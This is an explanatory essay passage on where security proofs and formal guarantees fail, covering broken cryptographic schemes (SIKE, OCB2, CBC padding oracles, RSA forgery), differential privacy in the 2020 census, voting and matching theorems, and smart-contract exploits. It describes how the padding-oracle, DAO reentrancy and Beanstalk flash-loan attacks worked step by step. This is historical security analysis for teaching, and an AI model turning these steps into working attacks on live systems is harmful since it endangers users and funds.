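SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers proved it secure on the assumption that a problem about maps between elliptic curves, public since 2011, was hard. In July 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for new encryption standards. By the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE required users to publish some extra points along with their curves, and the attack exploited these points using a theorem from 1997. The security proof was still valid, but it no longer gave any assurance that SIKE was secure, because the attack had shown its assumption to be false.

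HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST process, suffered a similar but milder break in 2026. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported an attack found with its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but a hidden symmetry roughly halved its effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme, which no production system was using.

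The security proof for OCB2 was wrong, although its assumption about the underlying cipher was sound. OCB2 encrypts a message and adds a tag that lets the recipient detect any change. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that a forger would have to defeat the cipher, and it became an international standard in 2009. In late 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of a single well-chosen message can produce a forgery that always passes. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to reading messages, and the combined paper appeared in 2019. The proof relied on a component that was secure only if nobody used it in two different modes with the same setting, and an attacker could make OCB2 violate this condition. Readers missed the error for 14 years. A proof assistant would have rejected the step without a proof that the condition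 held.

A correct proof from a true assumption can still fail if the model omits something the attacker can observe. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that SSL, the protocol then protecting web traffic, combined authentication with encryption securely when it used a common type of encryption called CBC. In the model, the attacker learns only whether the recipient accepts or rejects each message. Real SSL also added padding, because CBC encrypts blocks of fixed length and the last block is seldom full. In a common padding format, one byte of padding has the value 1, two bytes each have the value 2, and so on.

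Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 that an attacker can decrypt CBC-encrypted messages with the help of a server that reveals whether the padding was valid. In CBC, changing a byte in one encrypted block predictably changes the corresponding byte of the next block when it is decrypted. The attacker tries all 256 changes to a byte to find the one that the server accepts as valid padding. The corresponding decrypted byte is then almost certainly 1, and the attacker can calculate its original value. Recovering a 16-byte block this way takes at most 4,096 tries, compared with up to 2^128 to guess the key.

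SSL encrypted its error messages, so an attacker could not read them. But a server that found bad padding skipped the next check and replied slightly sooner. In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues used this timing difference to recover a password from an encrypted email connection. Krawczyk's theorem did not rule out the attack because its model included neither padding nor response times.

### Forging RSA signatures without the key

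A recent attack on RSA has reopened the question of what a security proof should assume an attacker can request. According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, researchers forged signatures for 1,024-bit keys in September 2026. Standards bodies had already deprecated keys of that size, but the technique also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

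Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, repeated the attack on the same key in November. Antipov (2026) reports the figures in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. The first team needed five months and 1,380 core-years of computing (one core-year is a single processor core running for a year). DeepMind's two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and cut the computing to 391 core-years, spread over as many as 300,000 cores for 3.2 days. Most of the saving came from better code and organisation, not new mathematics. Factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, so a forgery takes less than a thousandth of the computing needed to solve the problem that people usually cite as the reason to trust RSA.

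However, the attacker first has to get about four billion answers from the signing device, on data the attacker chooses. DeepMind used a software stand-in for the device and a target it had fixed in advance. The attack doesn't apply if the device hashes messages itself. Rabin's scheme has a better theorem but would do far worse under the same conditions, because an unprotected Rabin signer would reveal its primes after an answer or two.

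DeepMind's other result concerns the assumption that factoring is hard. It is a method for breaking many 1,024-bit keys by sharing preparatory work among them. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and each further key then takes about one-thirtieth as much. Breaking 1,000 keys would take about as much work as breaking 34 separately. Nobody has run the method yet, and the saving is an estimate from a mathematical model. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure against both results.

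### Proving false statements

SP1, described in the previous section, produces evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. Security arguments for systems of this kind often rely on the Fiat–Shamir method. The method starts from an exchange between a server and a client. The server claims that a program gave a certain output and commits to a record of its work. The client then asks a randomly chosen question about that record. If the server lied and could not predict the question, it will almost certainly be unable to answer.

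In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without the client. The server applies a hash function to its commitment and treats the result as the question. Anyone can check the exchange later. Cryptographers prove this secure in the random oracle model, which replaces the hash function with a totally random one, so that a cheating server can do no better than guess.

The random oracle model treats a hash function as totally random, but a real hash function is a short public program that other programs can run. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) uses this fact to attack a standard protocol for checking computations. Earlier counterexamples used protocols designed to fail. The attack puts the hash function inside the program whose output is being checked, so that the program can compute the client's supposedly unpredictable question and prepare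 for it. Nobody can write such a program in the random oracle model, so the proof doesn't cover it.

For any program and any output, true or false, an attacker can write a second program that behaves identically to the first and then produce an accepted proof that the second program gave that output. Testing the second program would reveal nothing wrong, so a security guarantee would have to depend on how the program is written.

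Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warns in *How to prove false statements (Part 2)* (2025) that idealised models sometimes create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but highly contrived, and doesn't expect it to break real systems. The risk from this attack depends largely on who chooses the program, so it is small for a bank that checks proofs about software it wrote itself and larger for a public network that accepts programs from strangers.

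### Is "provable security" a fair name?

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, objected to the term "provable security" long before these cases. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, they argued that the theorem-and-proof format often produces confusing and misleading papers. One of their examples was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA. Its designers published a security proof in 1994, industry adopted it, and in 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other cryptographers repaired the proof for RSA, but with a weaker bound.

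They also complained about the size of the bounds. Suppose a reduction turns any attack that takes T steps into a factoring method that takes 2^60 × T steps, and suppose factoring takes 2^80 steps. The proof then guarantees only that the attack takes at least 2^20 steps, about a million, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The theorem and the assumption are both true, but the user has learned nothing useful. Rabin's reduction doesn't have this problem, because it calls the decryptor only twice on average.

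Oded Goldreich defended rigorous analysis against its critics in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell make a more practical defence in their textbook, which is that everyone can study a precisely stated assumption and try to refute it. A scheme without a proof also rests on an assumption, that the scheme itself is secure, and perhaps only a handful of people have tested it. A reduction bases the scheme's security on the difficulty of a problem that many people work on. Factoring even has public test cases. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude in September 2026 to adapt factoring software and factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days.

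I think this defence holds for SIKE, because outsiders tested and refuted the assumption before the scheme became a standard. It doesn't work for OCB2 or the padding attack, because studying the underlying ciphers would not have exposed either fault.

The defence also assumes that people who refute an assumption will say so. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government but did not publish the methods or name the affected schemes. US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two companies write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Withholding the details gives defenders time to switch to newer schemes, but in the meantime outsiders can't tell which published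 proofs rest on a refuted assumption.

### Differential privacy and the 2020 census

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics while protecting individuals' privacy. Its proof doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard, and it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who already knows everything about everyone else. Its main weakness is that the strength of the protection depends on a number that officials choose.

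By law, the US Census Bureau must keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes tables for areas as small as a city block. If one table shows a single resident over 80 on a block, and another breaks down the over-80s by race, a reader can combine them to learn that person's race. Adding random noise to the tables makes such inferences less certain.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. Let M be the procedure that turns a database into published figures, with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible publications,

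Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's answers can't make any given set of published figures more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. When ε is zero, the figures don't depend on anybody's answers, so they are perfectly private but useless. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

In a simple example, each person answers a yes-or-no survey question truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4. A published "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. A single published answer is only weak evidence of that person's true answer, but a statistician who knows the rate of lying can still estimate the national share of people whose true answer is yes.

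In June 2021, the Bureau set the total ε for the 2020 redistricting data at 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing units. The table gives the bound for 17.14 and for two smaller values the Bureau had used in test releases. The last column is for an attacker who initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a person gave a certain answer rather than one particular alternative, and shows how high the theorem allows that chance to rise.

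| ε | e^ε | One in a million can become at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (for comparison) | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 4 (test release) | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 10.3 (test release, April 2021) | 29,700 | about 3% |
| 17.14 (final) | 27.8 million | about 97% |

At the final ε value of 17.14, each person in the survey would need to lie with a probability of only one in 27.8 million. A government could publish the names and answers of all of some 331 million residents, with about twelve lies among them, and still satisfy the definition.

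The Bureau instead spread its noise over many tables and levels of geography, and the bound describes the worst case, so the real risk was probably much lower. Showing this requires studying the Bureau's actual procedure and simulating attacks on it, because the theorem alone does not rule out an attacker reaching near-certainty. The Bureau also used a slightly looser definition, which adds 10^−10 to the right-hand side of the bound, and it published some figures, including state populations, without any noise.

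Many data users had the opposite complaint, that the figures were too noisy. Alabama sued in 2021, with support from 16 other states, arguing that the Bureau was giving states distorted numbers for drawing electoral districts. A three-judge federal panel declined to block the method. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard found that one set of test data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper doubted that the old methods had been dangerous.

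The Bureau based its case on an attack it had carried out on its own 2010 tables. Its staff reconstructed a record for every resident, matched the records to commercial databases, and correctly identified about 17% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper replied that chance could explain much of the reconstruction's success. In 2023 Bureau researchers and colleagues answered that for 3.4 million people who stood out from their neighbours, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, which guessing from the neighbours would not achieve. The Bureau responded to the complaint about accuracy by raising ε and advising users to combine blocks so that the errors would largely cancel out.

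The Trump administration has since overruled the Bureau. An order of June 2026 bans it from using statistical noise to protect privacy, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026). If the ban stands, the 2030 census can't use the 2020 method. The Bureau must still keep responses confidential, so the obvious alternative is to publish less. Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families warns in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that the restrictions could reduce the data available for health policy research. Bureau officials have conceded that the ban will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

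## Theorems about voting and matching rules, and rules run as code

The same ballots can elect different candidates under different counting rules, as in the earlier example with A, B and 100 voters. Economists and philosophers began to study counting rules as mathematical objects in the mid-twentieth century, partly hoping to find one that nobody could reasonably dispute. The best-known results are proofs that no rule has all the properties people would like.

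### Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite

The American economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that take each voter's ranking of the candidates and return one ranking for the whole group. He required a rule to work for every possible set of ballots and to meet three more conditions. If every voter ranks A above B, the group must too. The group's order of A and B may depend only on how the voters order those two, not on where they put C. There must be no dictator, a voter whose preferences the group always follows. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule meets all these conditions.

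Counting first choices breaks the condition about C. In the example with 100 voters, A finishes ahead of B, but B would beat A if C withdrew, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Taking a majority vote on each pair of candidates avoids this problem but creates another, which three voters are enough to show:

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
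| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking.

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a similar limit on honest voting. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three candidates can win, either one voter always decides the result, or in some election a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

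The same three ballots prove this for every rule that elects any candidate whom more than half the voters put first. Suppose the rule elects A, whom voter 2 likes least. If voter 2 falsely puts C first, C has two of the three first places and wins, and voter 2 prefers C to A. Similarly, if the rule elects B, voter 3 can gain by putting A first, and if it elects C, voter 1 can gain by putting B first. The full theorem covers the remaining rules too.

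Both results are rigorous proofs, but they prove limits on institutions instead of guaranteeing that an institution works. It is impossible to design a voting rule for three or more candidates that never rewards tactical voting, has no dictator and leaves nothing to chance.

The theorems also help designers see which condition to relax. With two candidates, majority vote never rewards a false ballot. When voters are setting a number, such as a tax rate, choosing the median never rewards one either, provided each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. A voter who wants a rate below the median can move the median only by claiming to want one above it, which moves the result further from the rate they want.

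Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a voter can gain by lying in at least one situation, but they didn't prove that such situations are common or easy to find. Voter 2 had to know how the other two would vote, which is much harder with a million voters.

### Why applicants should tell the truth

Assigning people to university places escapes the theorem because applicants care mostly about their own place, not about who gets the others. A rule for this task doesn't have to cope with every possible ranking of overall results. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. For an applicant with the true ranking P, this means that for every false ranking P′ and every set of reports Q from the other applicants,

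the place the applicant gets from (P, Q) is at least as good, judged by P, as the place from (P′, Q).

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, has this property for applicants. Each applicant first applies to their favourite college. Each college provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of its places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, which compares them with the applicants it is holding and may reject one of them to make room. When there are no more applications to make, the provisional places become final.

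In an example adapted from *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023), three colleges have one place each, and college Z will take anyone.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Gil | X | Y | Z |
| College X | Ana | Gil | Ben |
| College Y | Ben | Gil | Ana |

Ana applies to Y, while Ben and Gil apply to X. X keeps Gil and rejects Ben, who then applies to Y. Y prefers Ben to Ana and drops her. Ana then applies to X, which drops Gil for her. Gil applies to Y, which rejects him because it prefers Ben, so Gil goes to Z. The result is Ana at X, Ben at Y and Gil at Z.

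If the colleges instead made their decisions final in every round, Y would take Ana and X would take Gil in the first round, so Ben would find Y full and end up at Z. He could have secured Y by pretending it was his first choice. Deferred acceptance removes this reason to lie, because when Ben applies to Y in the second round, the college compares him with Ana exactly as it would have in the first. Applying to X first doesn't hurt his chances at Y.

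Gil can't get a better result than Z with any list, because each of the other colleges ends up with someone it prefers to him. If he guessed this and listed only Z, he would still get Z, and Ana and Ben would both get their first choices. A false list can therefore change other people's results without harming the person who submits it.

According to *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022), Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that applicants in general do best by ranking colleges truthfully. Colleges, however, can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

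### What applicants do

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that people may not recognise, trust or follow the best strategy even when a mechanism is strategy-proof. It is hard to find out whether they do, because researchers seldom know what applicants truly want.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found a way round this. Israel's graduate programmes in psychology adopted deferred acceptance in 2014, as two of the three researchers had proposed. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarship was prestigious and carried no conditions, and the rankings were secret. Applicants who ranked the unfunded version higher, or listed only that version, had almost certainly misreported their preferences.

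In the 2014 and 2015 matches, 704 lists included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funding, and 137 of these (19.5%) contained such a misreport. The organisers had told applicants in every email and letter that a false list could only hurt them. In a telephone survey, applicants most often explained the misreport by saying that they thought their chances of funding were slim or that they hoped to improve their odds of admission. Only three blamed misunderstanding or mistrust of the system. Applicants whom no programme would accept were more than twice as likely to misreport as the others. The true rate was probably higher, since this method can't detect someone who lists their second-favourite programme first.

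The system that assigns American medical graduates to hospital residencies is much older. Its current version isn't quite strategy-proof, because it adjusts for special cases such as couples, but simulations suggest that at most nine of the 20,000 or more applicants in a year could gain from submitting a false preference list. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. About 17% said their list did not give their true order of preference, but only 5% said they had chosen it strategically. Most of the others mentioned a partner, family or location, and may have thought that "preferences" meant only the quality of the programme.

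The 5% figure is the better estimate of how many misunderstood the rules, but it depends on volunteers being frank, and the Israeli survey gives reason to doubt that they are. Of the 53 people it reached whose lists contained an obvious misreport, only 29 admitted it.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the prizes. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task for money just after they had been through the real match, and 23% misreported their preferences. In *Misunderstanding the Match* (2020), Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues found that 88 of 140 third-year students at one medical school expected their "perceived competitiveness" to have at least a moderate influence on their lists, although it should have none in a strategy-proof system.

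### Do the misreports matter?

Artemov and colleagues reply that most of these misreports did not leave the applicant worse off. They compared three studies that all identified false lists by finding applicants who turned down a scholarship in the lists they submitted. The last column shows the share of misreporting applicants who would have got a different result if they had corrected their own list.

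| Admissions | Applicants studied | Misreported | Correction would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, colleges | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 4–9% |
| Australia, colleges | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 1–20% |
| Israel, psychology | 672 | 130 (19%) | 2–8% |

Like Gil, most of these applicants had no chance of the place they left out or ranked too low. Artemov and colleagues also proved that in large markets, if people avoid misreports that would leave them much worse off, the final assignment will be very close to the one that honest lists would have produced, even if nearly every list is false.

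This is a strong defence of the method's results, but a small share of a large market can still be many people. In Hungary, between 669 and 1,479 applicants would have got a different result. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* quotes an earlier estimate that applicants there lost an average of $3,000 to $3,500 when a misreport was costly. In Israel, between three and ten people lost scholarships worth at least $2,050 a year.

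The false lists can also mislead officials. A school that a pupil left out as hopeless looks like one the pupil didn't want, so an official who wanted to open good schools to disadvantaged pupils could easily conclude that few of those pupils were interested. When Artemov and colleagues simulated a change in admission rules, predictions based on the old lists gave the wrong place for 40% of applicants. A method that estimated preferences only from the colleges that applicants could have got into was wrong for 4.5%.

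Some misreports may not be mistakes. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* suggests that students may leave out a school they would love to attend to spare themselves the disappointment of rejection. If so, the proof is still valid, but its assumption that people care only about which school they get is false.

### Auctions with an obvious best move

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) examines whether a designer can make the best strategy easier to see. It compares two auctions that standard theory treats as almost the same. In one, the second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an object is worth $10 to you. Bidding $11 instead of $10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then you win at a price above $10 and lose money. Bidding less than $10 can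 only make you miss a chance to buy the object for less than it is worth to you. The best bid is therefore $10, but in laboratory experiments people often bid more.

In a clock auction, the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one is left. Someone who values the object at $10 should stay in until the price reaches $10 and then leave. A bidder who quits at $7 pays nothing and gets nothing, which is the worst that can happen to one who follows this plan. Above $10, a bidder who stays in either wins at a loss or gets nothing.

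Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible outcome from the first point where the two differ is at least as good as the other's best possible outcome from that point. The sealed-bid auction fails this test because someone who bids $10 might win nothing, while someone who bids $11 might win the object for $5. To see that $10 is still the better bid, a bidder has to compare the two bids case by case, holding the rivals' bids fixed.

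Li tested three pairs of rules in the laboratory. Both rules in each pair were strategy-proof and had the same outcome in theory, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, people chose the best strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof rule, even after five rounds with feedback. In one of the versions that was not obviously strategy-proof, groups of four people each ranked four cash prizes, and a computer allocated the prizes in order of a random priority score. The best strategy was to rank the prizes from largest to smallest, but 29% of the lists did not. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that people with the lowest priority score were about three times as likely to misreport as those with the highest. Because the scores were assigned at random, expecting to do badly was itself a cause of misreporting. Most of the mistakes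 disappeared when people took turns choosing from the remaining prizes.

Obviousness may explain only part of the improvement. A later experiment in Berlin repeated Li's auctions and added intermediate formats. Showing people a rising clock after they submitted sealed bids accounted for about half of the improvement. Most of the rest came from letting bidders see how many rivals remained. Bidding live, the feature that makes the best strategy obvious in Li's sense, had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

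Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof*, proved that no procedure can in general produce the result of deferred acceptance and also make honesty obviously best for applicants. Proofs in this field also need checking. Li (2019), in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, corrected one of the 2017 theorems because, in a corner case, the published proof established something weaker than the theorem claimed.

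### French benefit law as a program

Applicants can misunderstand a rule that a computer applies correctly. Programmers can also misunderstand the law they are supposed to put into code, and Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala to prevent this.

Laws tend to state a general rule first and the exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their home keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free. A later paragraph raises the figure to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who used it on a different sale in the previous two years. In most programming languages, the programmer has to put the special cases first. In Catala, the programmer writes each rule beside the paragraph it comes from and marks which rules are exceptions to earlier ones, so a lawyer can compare the code with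 the law. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, Catala reports a conflict.

Merigoux and colleagues translated the whole calculation of French family benefits, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code. Their test cases gave the same results as the government's online simulator. The simulator left out children in the care of social services, so they checked that case by reading its source code, which is part of a project called OpenFisca. While doing so, they found that OpenFisca had missed a different rule, which exempts families with one child in the overseas territories from the income cap. Its developers corrected the code.

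A second, independent translation of the same law exposed this error. Catala also comes with a machine-checked proof, but the proof did not find the error. It shows that the central step of translating Catala into an ordinary program preserves the meaning, and it does not cover the whole language or the working compiler. A proof of the OpenFisca program would have caught the mistake only if the specification included the exemption, and someone who missed it in the code could easily have missed it in the specification too.

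The method also depends on lawyers noticing when the code is wrong. Merigoux and colleagues reversed one comparison in part of the code for Section 121, then showed that part to 18 French law students with no programming experience. Seven said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, and only two of those seven spotted the change. The researchers found this encouraging given that the students had only a two-hour introduction, but it is a weak basis for certifying code.

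The law leaves some questions unanswered, such as what date is one month after 31 January. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes problems with Catala's original handling of dates and a new check for calculations whose result depends on how the program rounds dates. *CUTECat* (2024) adds a tool that automatically tests laws written in Catala. A court or legislature still has to fill any gaps these tools find.

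### A certified vote count in New South Wales

New South Wales, Australia, counted its 2012 council elections with officially certified software. Conway, Blom and colleagues wrote their own version of the software and found an error in the certified one that probably kept a candidate from being elected (*An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, 2016).

In these elections, a candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and some of the candidate's ballots then pass to the voters' next choices. The computer chooses these ballots at random from the last transfer of votes to that candidate. In the town of Griffith, Paul Rossetto had received 79, 0 and 4 votes from other winners. Another candidate was then eliminated, and 99 more votes took Rossetto over the quota. The software should have chosen only from those 99 votes, but it chose from all 182.

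The extra ballots helped Alison Balind overtake Rina Mercuri for a seat. Because the count is partly random, Conway and colleagues ran their version of it a million times. Mercuri won about 91% of the time under what they took to be the correct rule, and about 10% of the time with the error. They stress that they can't be certain of their own count, since the law is vague and their code may have bugs too.

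The official specification contradicted itself. One passage required counting only the transfer that took the candidate over the quota, but the step-by-step instructions in the next passage also included earlier transfers. An expert had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification, but neither noticed the contradiction. Conway and colleagues found it only after days of trying to reconcile their results with the official ones. In 2008, different software had handled a similar case correctly, so the state had in effect changed its election rules by changing its software.

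The programmers could have produced a machine-checked proof that the program followed the step-by-step instructions, and Mercuri would still have lost. If they had tried to prove that it satisfied both passages, they would have failed, because no program could satisfy both, and the failure would have led them to the contradiction. The benefit would have come from having to state the rule precisely, and someone who knew the law would still have had to decide which passage was right.

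The electoral commission corrected the error. Conway and colleagues found two more apparent errors in the 2016 elections, one in breaking three-way ties and one in rounding. They thought neither had changed who won, but they couldn't confirm this because the commission kept its source code private.

The Australian Capital Territory does publish its code, and researchers found three bugs, one of them in the law itself. To break a tie for last place, the law required officials to use the most recent round in which all the tied candidates had different totals, but there might be no such round. The programmers used a more sensible rule to make the count work, so an attempt to prove that the program followed the law would have failed.

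Even a perfect counting program depends on the file of votes it reads, which somebody has to check against the paper ballots.

### The DAO

On a blockchain, a program can hold both money and the rules for spending it. Ethereum is a public network of computers that runs such programs, known as smart contracts. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. In spring 2016, about 11,000 people put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in exchange for tokens that gave them votes on how to invest it. The fund's terms made the code the final authority on what had been agreed.

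A member who disagreed with the others could leave by moving their share into a new fund. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used this exit to take other people's money:

1. The attacker, who held some tokens, asked to leave.
2. The DAO moved the attacker's share of the ether into a new fund.
3. Before reducing the attacker's recorded balance, The DAO sent a small payment to the attacker's account.
4. The account was itself a program, and receiving a payment made it run. It asked to leave again.
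5. The recorded balance still showed the full share, so The DAO moved the same amount a second time, and the cycle repeated.

The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into the new fund, whose rules delayed any withdrawal for several weeks. The Ethereum community used that time to argue about what to do. In July most of the network made a political decision to override the code, adopting new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could recover it. A minority refused to rewrite the record and continued the old version as Ethereum Classic.

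A proof could have prevented this theft. The natural invariant is that the fund always holds enough ether to cover its members' recorded balances. Between steps 2 and 3 the ether has gone but the balance hasn't changed, so the invariant is false when The DAO hands control to an outside program. An attempted proof would have failed there, and the programmers could have fixed the code by reducing the balance before sending the ether. This assumes that the model allowed the recipient of a payment to call The DAO again. The faulty code would have passed in a model that treated a payment as a single step with no side effects.

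Proving the code correct would not have fixed The DAO's voting rule, because a program can carry out a flawed rule perfectly. In May 2016, three weeks before the theft, Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer had called for a moratorium on The DAO, partly because its rules discouraged people from voting no. Members who voted couldn't leave until the vote was over. Someone who expected a proposal to lose money therefore had a reason not to vote and remain free to leave, which left supporters overrepresented among the voters.

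### Beanstalk

Beanstalk, also on Ethereum, issued a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited certain assets received voting power in proportion to their deposits. A proposal could contain a program, and if the proposal passed, the program ran with control over everyone's deposits. For emergencies, the rules allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal once it had been public for a day.

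The attacker needed a two-thirds majority for only a moment, and a flash loan can provide one. A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction as if it had never happened, so the lender can offer enormous sums without security. In April 2022 the attack went as follows:

1. On 16 April the attacker submitted a proposal that would send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, along with another that presented itself as a donation to Ukraine.
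2. The attacker waited a day, as the rules required.
3. On 17 April the attacker took out about $1 billion in flash loans.
4. The attacker exchanged the money for assets that Beanstalk accepted, deposited them and received more than two-thirds of the votes.
5. The attacker used the emergency procedure to pass the proposal. Its program ran at once and handed over the assets.
6. The attacker repaid the loans and kept about $76 million.

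Steps 3 to 6 took place in one transaction, so no other member could respond between the vote and the transfer. Beanstalk lost about $182 million in total.

Beanstalk's program did what its rules described, unlike The DAO's. The proposal had been public for a day, and the votes came from real deposits and exceeded the required two-thirds. A machine-checked proof that the code followed these rules would have succeeded without preventing the attack.

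A different specification could have stopped the attack, such as "No deposit made after a proposal appears can count towards the vote on it." The emergency procedure violates this, so an attempt to prove that the procedure satisfies it would have failed. But the designers would have had to think of the danger first, and then a simple rule change would have protected them even without a proof. The new rule would also stop only borrowers who can't hold their tokens for a day. A rich attacker could still buy two-thirds of the votes in advance, or pay the people who hold them.

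The theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite wouldn't have helped either, because they take the list of voters as given. Beanstalk let anyone with enough money join the list, outvote everybody else and leave within seconds. Before its relaunch that August, Beanstalk gave a group of people the keys to approve changes, so Beanstalk's members had to trust the key-holders instead of the token vote.

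An anecdote about the logician Kurt Gödel concerns the same danger in the US Constitution. While preparing for his citizenship hearing in 1947, Gödel reportedly told his friend, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, that he had found a way for the country to legally become a dictatorship. At the hearing, he began to explain this to the judge, who changed the subject. The story comes mainly from an account Morgenstern wrote decades later, which doesn't describe the loophole. A popular guess is that the article on amendments can be used to amend itself, making later changes easier.

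## Why no proof covers a whole real-world system

A proof that Beanstalk's program followed its rules would have left out the lenders, the attacker and the purpose of the vote. Critics of "provable" safety argue that every proof leaves something out, and they give four reasons. Some say that no algorithm can check every program. Others say that a proof is about a model, and only experience can show whether the model matches the world. A third group doubts that anybody can write down everything people want from a system. A fourth points out that the people who write proofs make mistakes. The argument about algorithms matters least in practice, although it has the most impressive mathematics behind it.

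### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some programs stop and others run forever. Deciding which will happen is known as the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it for every program and every input. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong in either case, so the algorithm can't exist.

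In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is naming the right winner for every list of ballots. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

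The proof turns a question about stopping into a question about the property. Let C be a correct vote counter. Given any program M and any input w, write a new program N that works as follows:

1. N receives a list of ballots and sets it aside.
2. N runs M on w and ignores the result.
3. If M stops, N counts the ballots exactly as C does.

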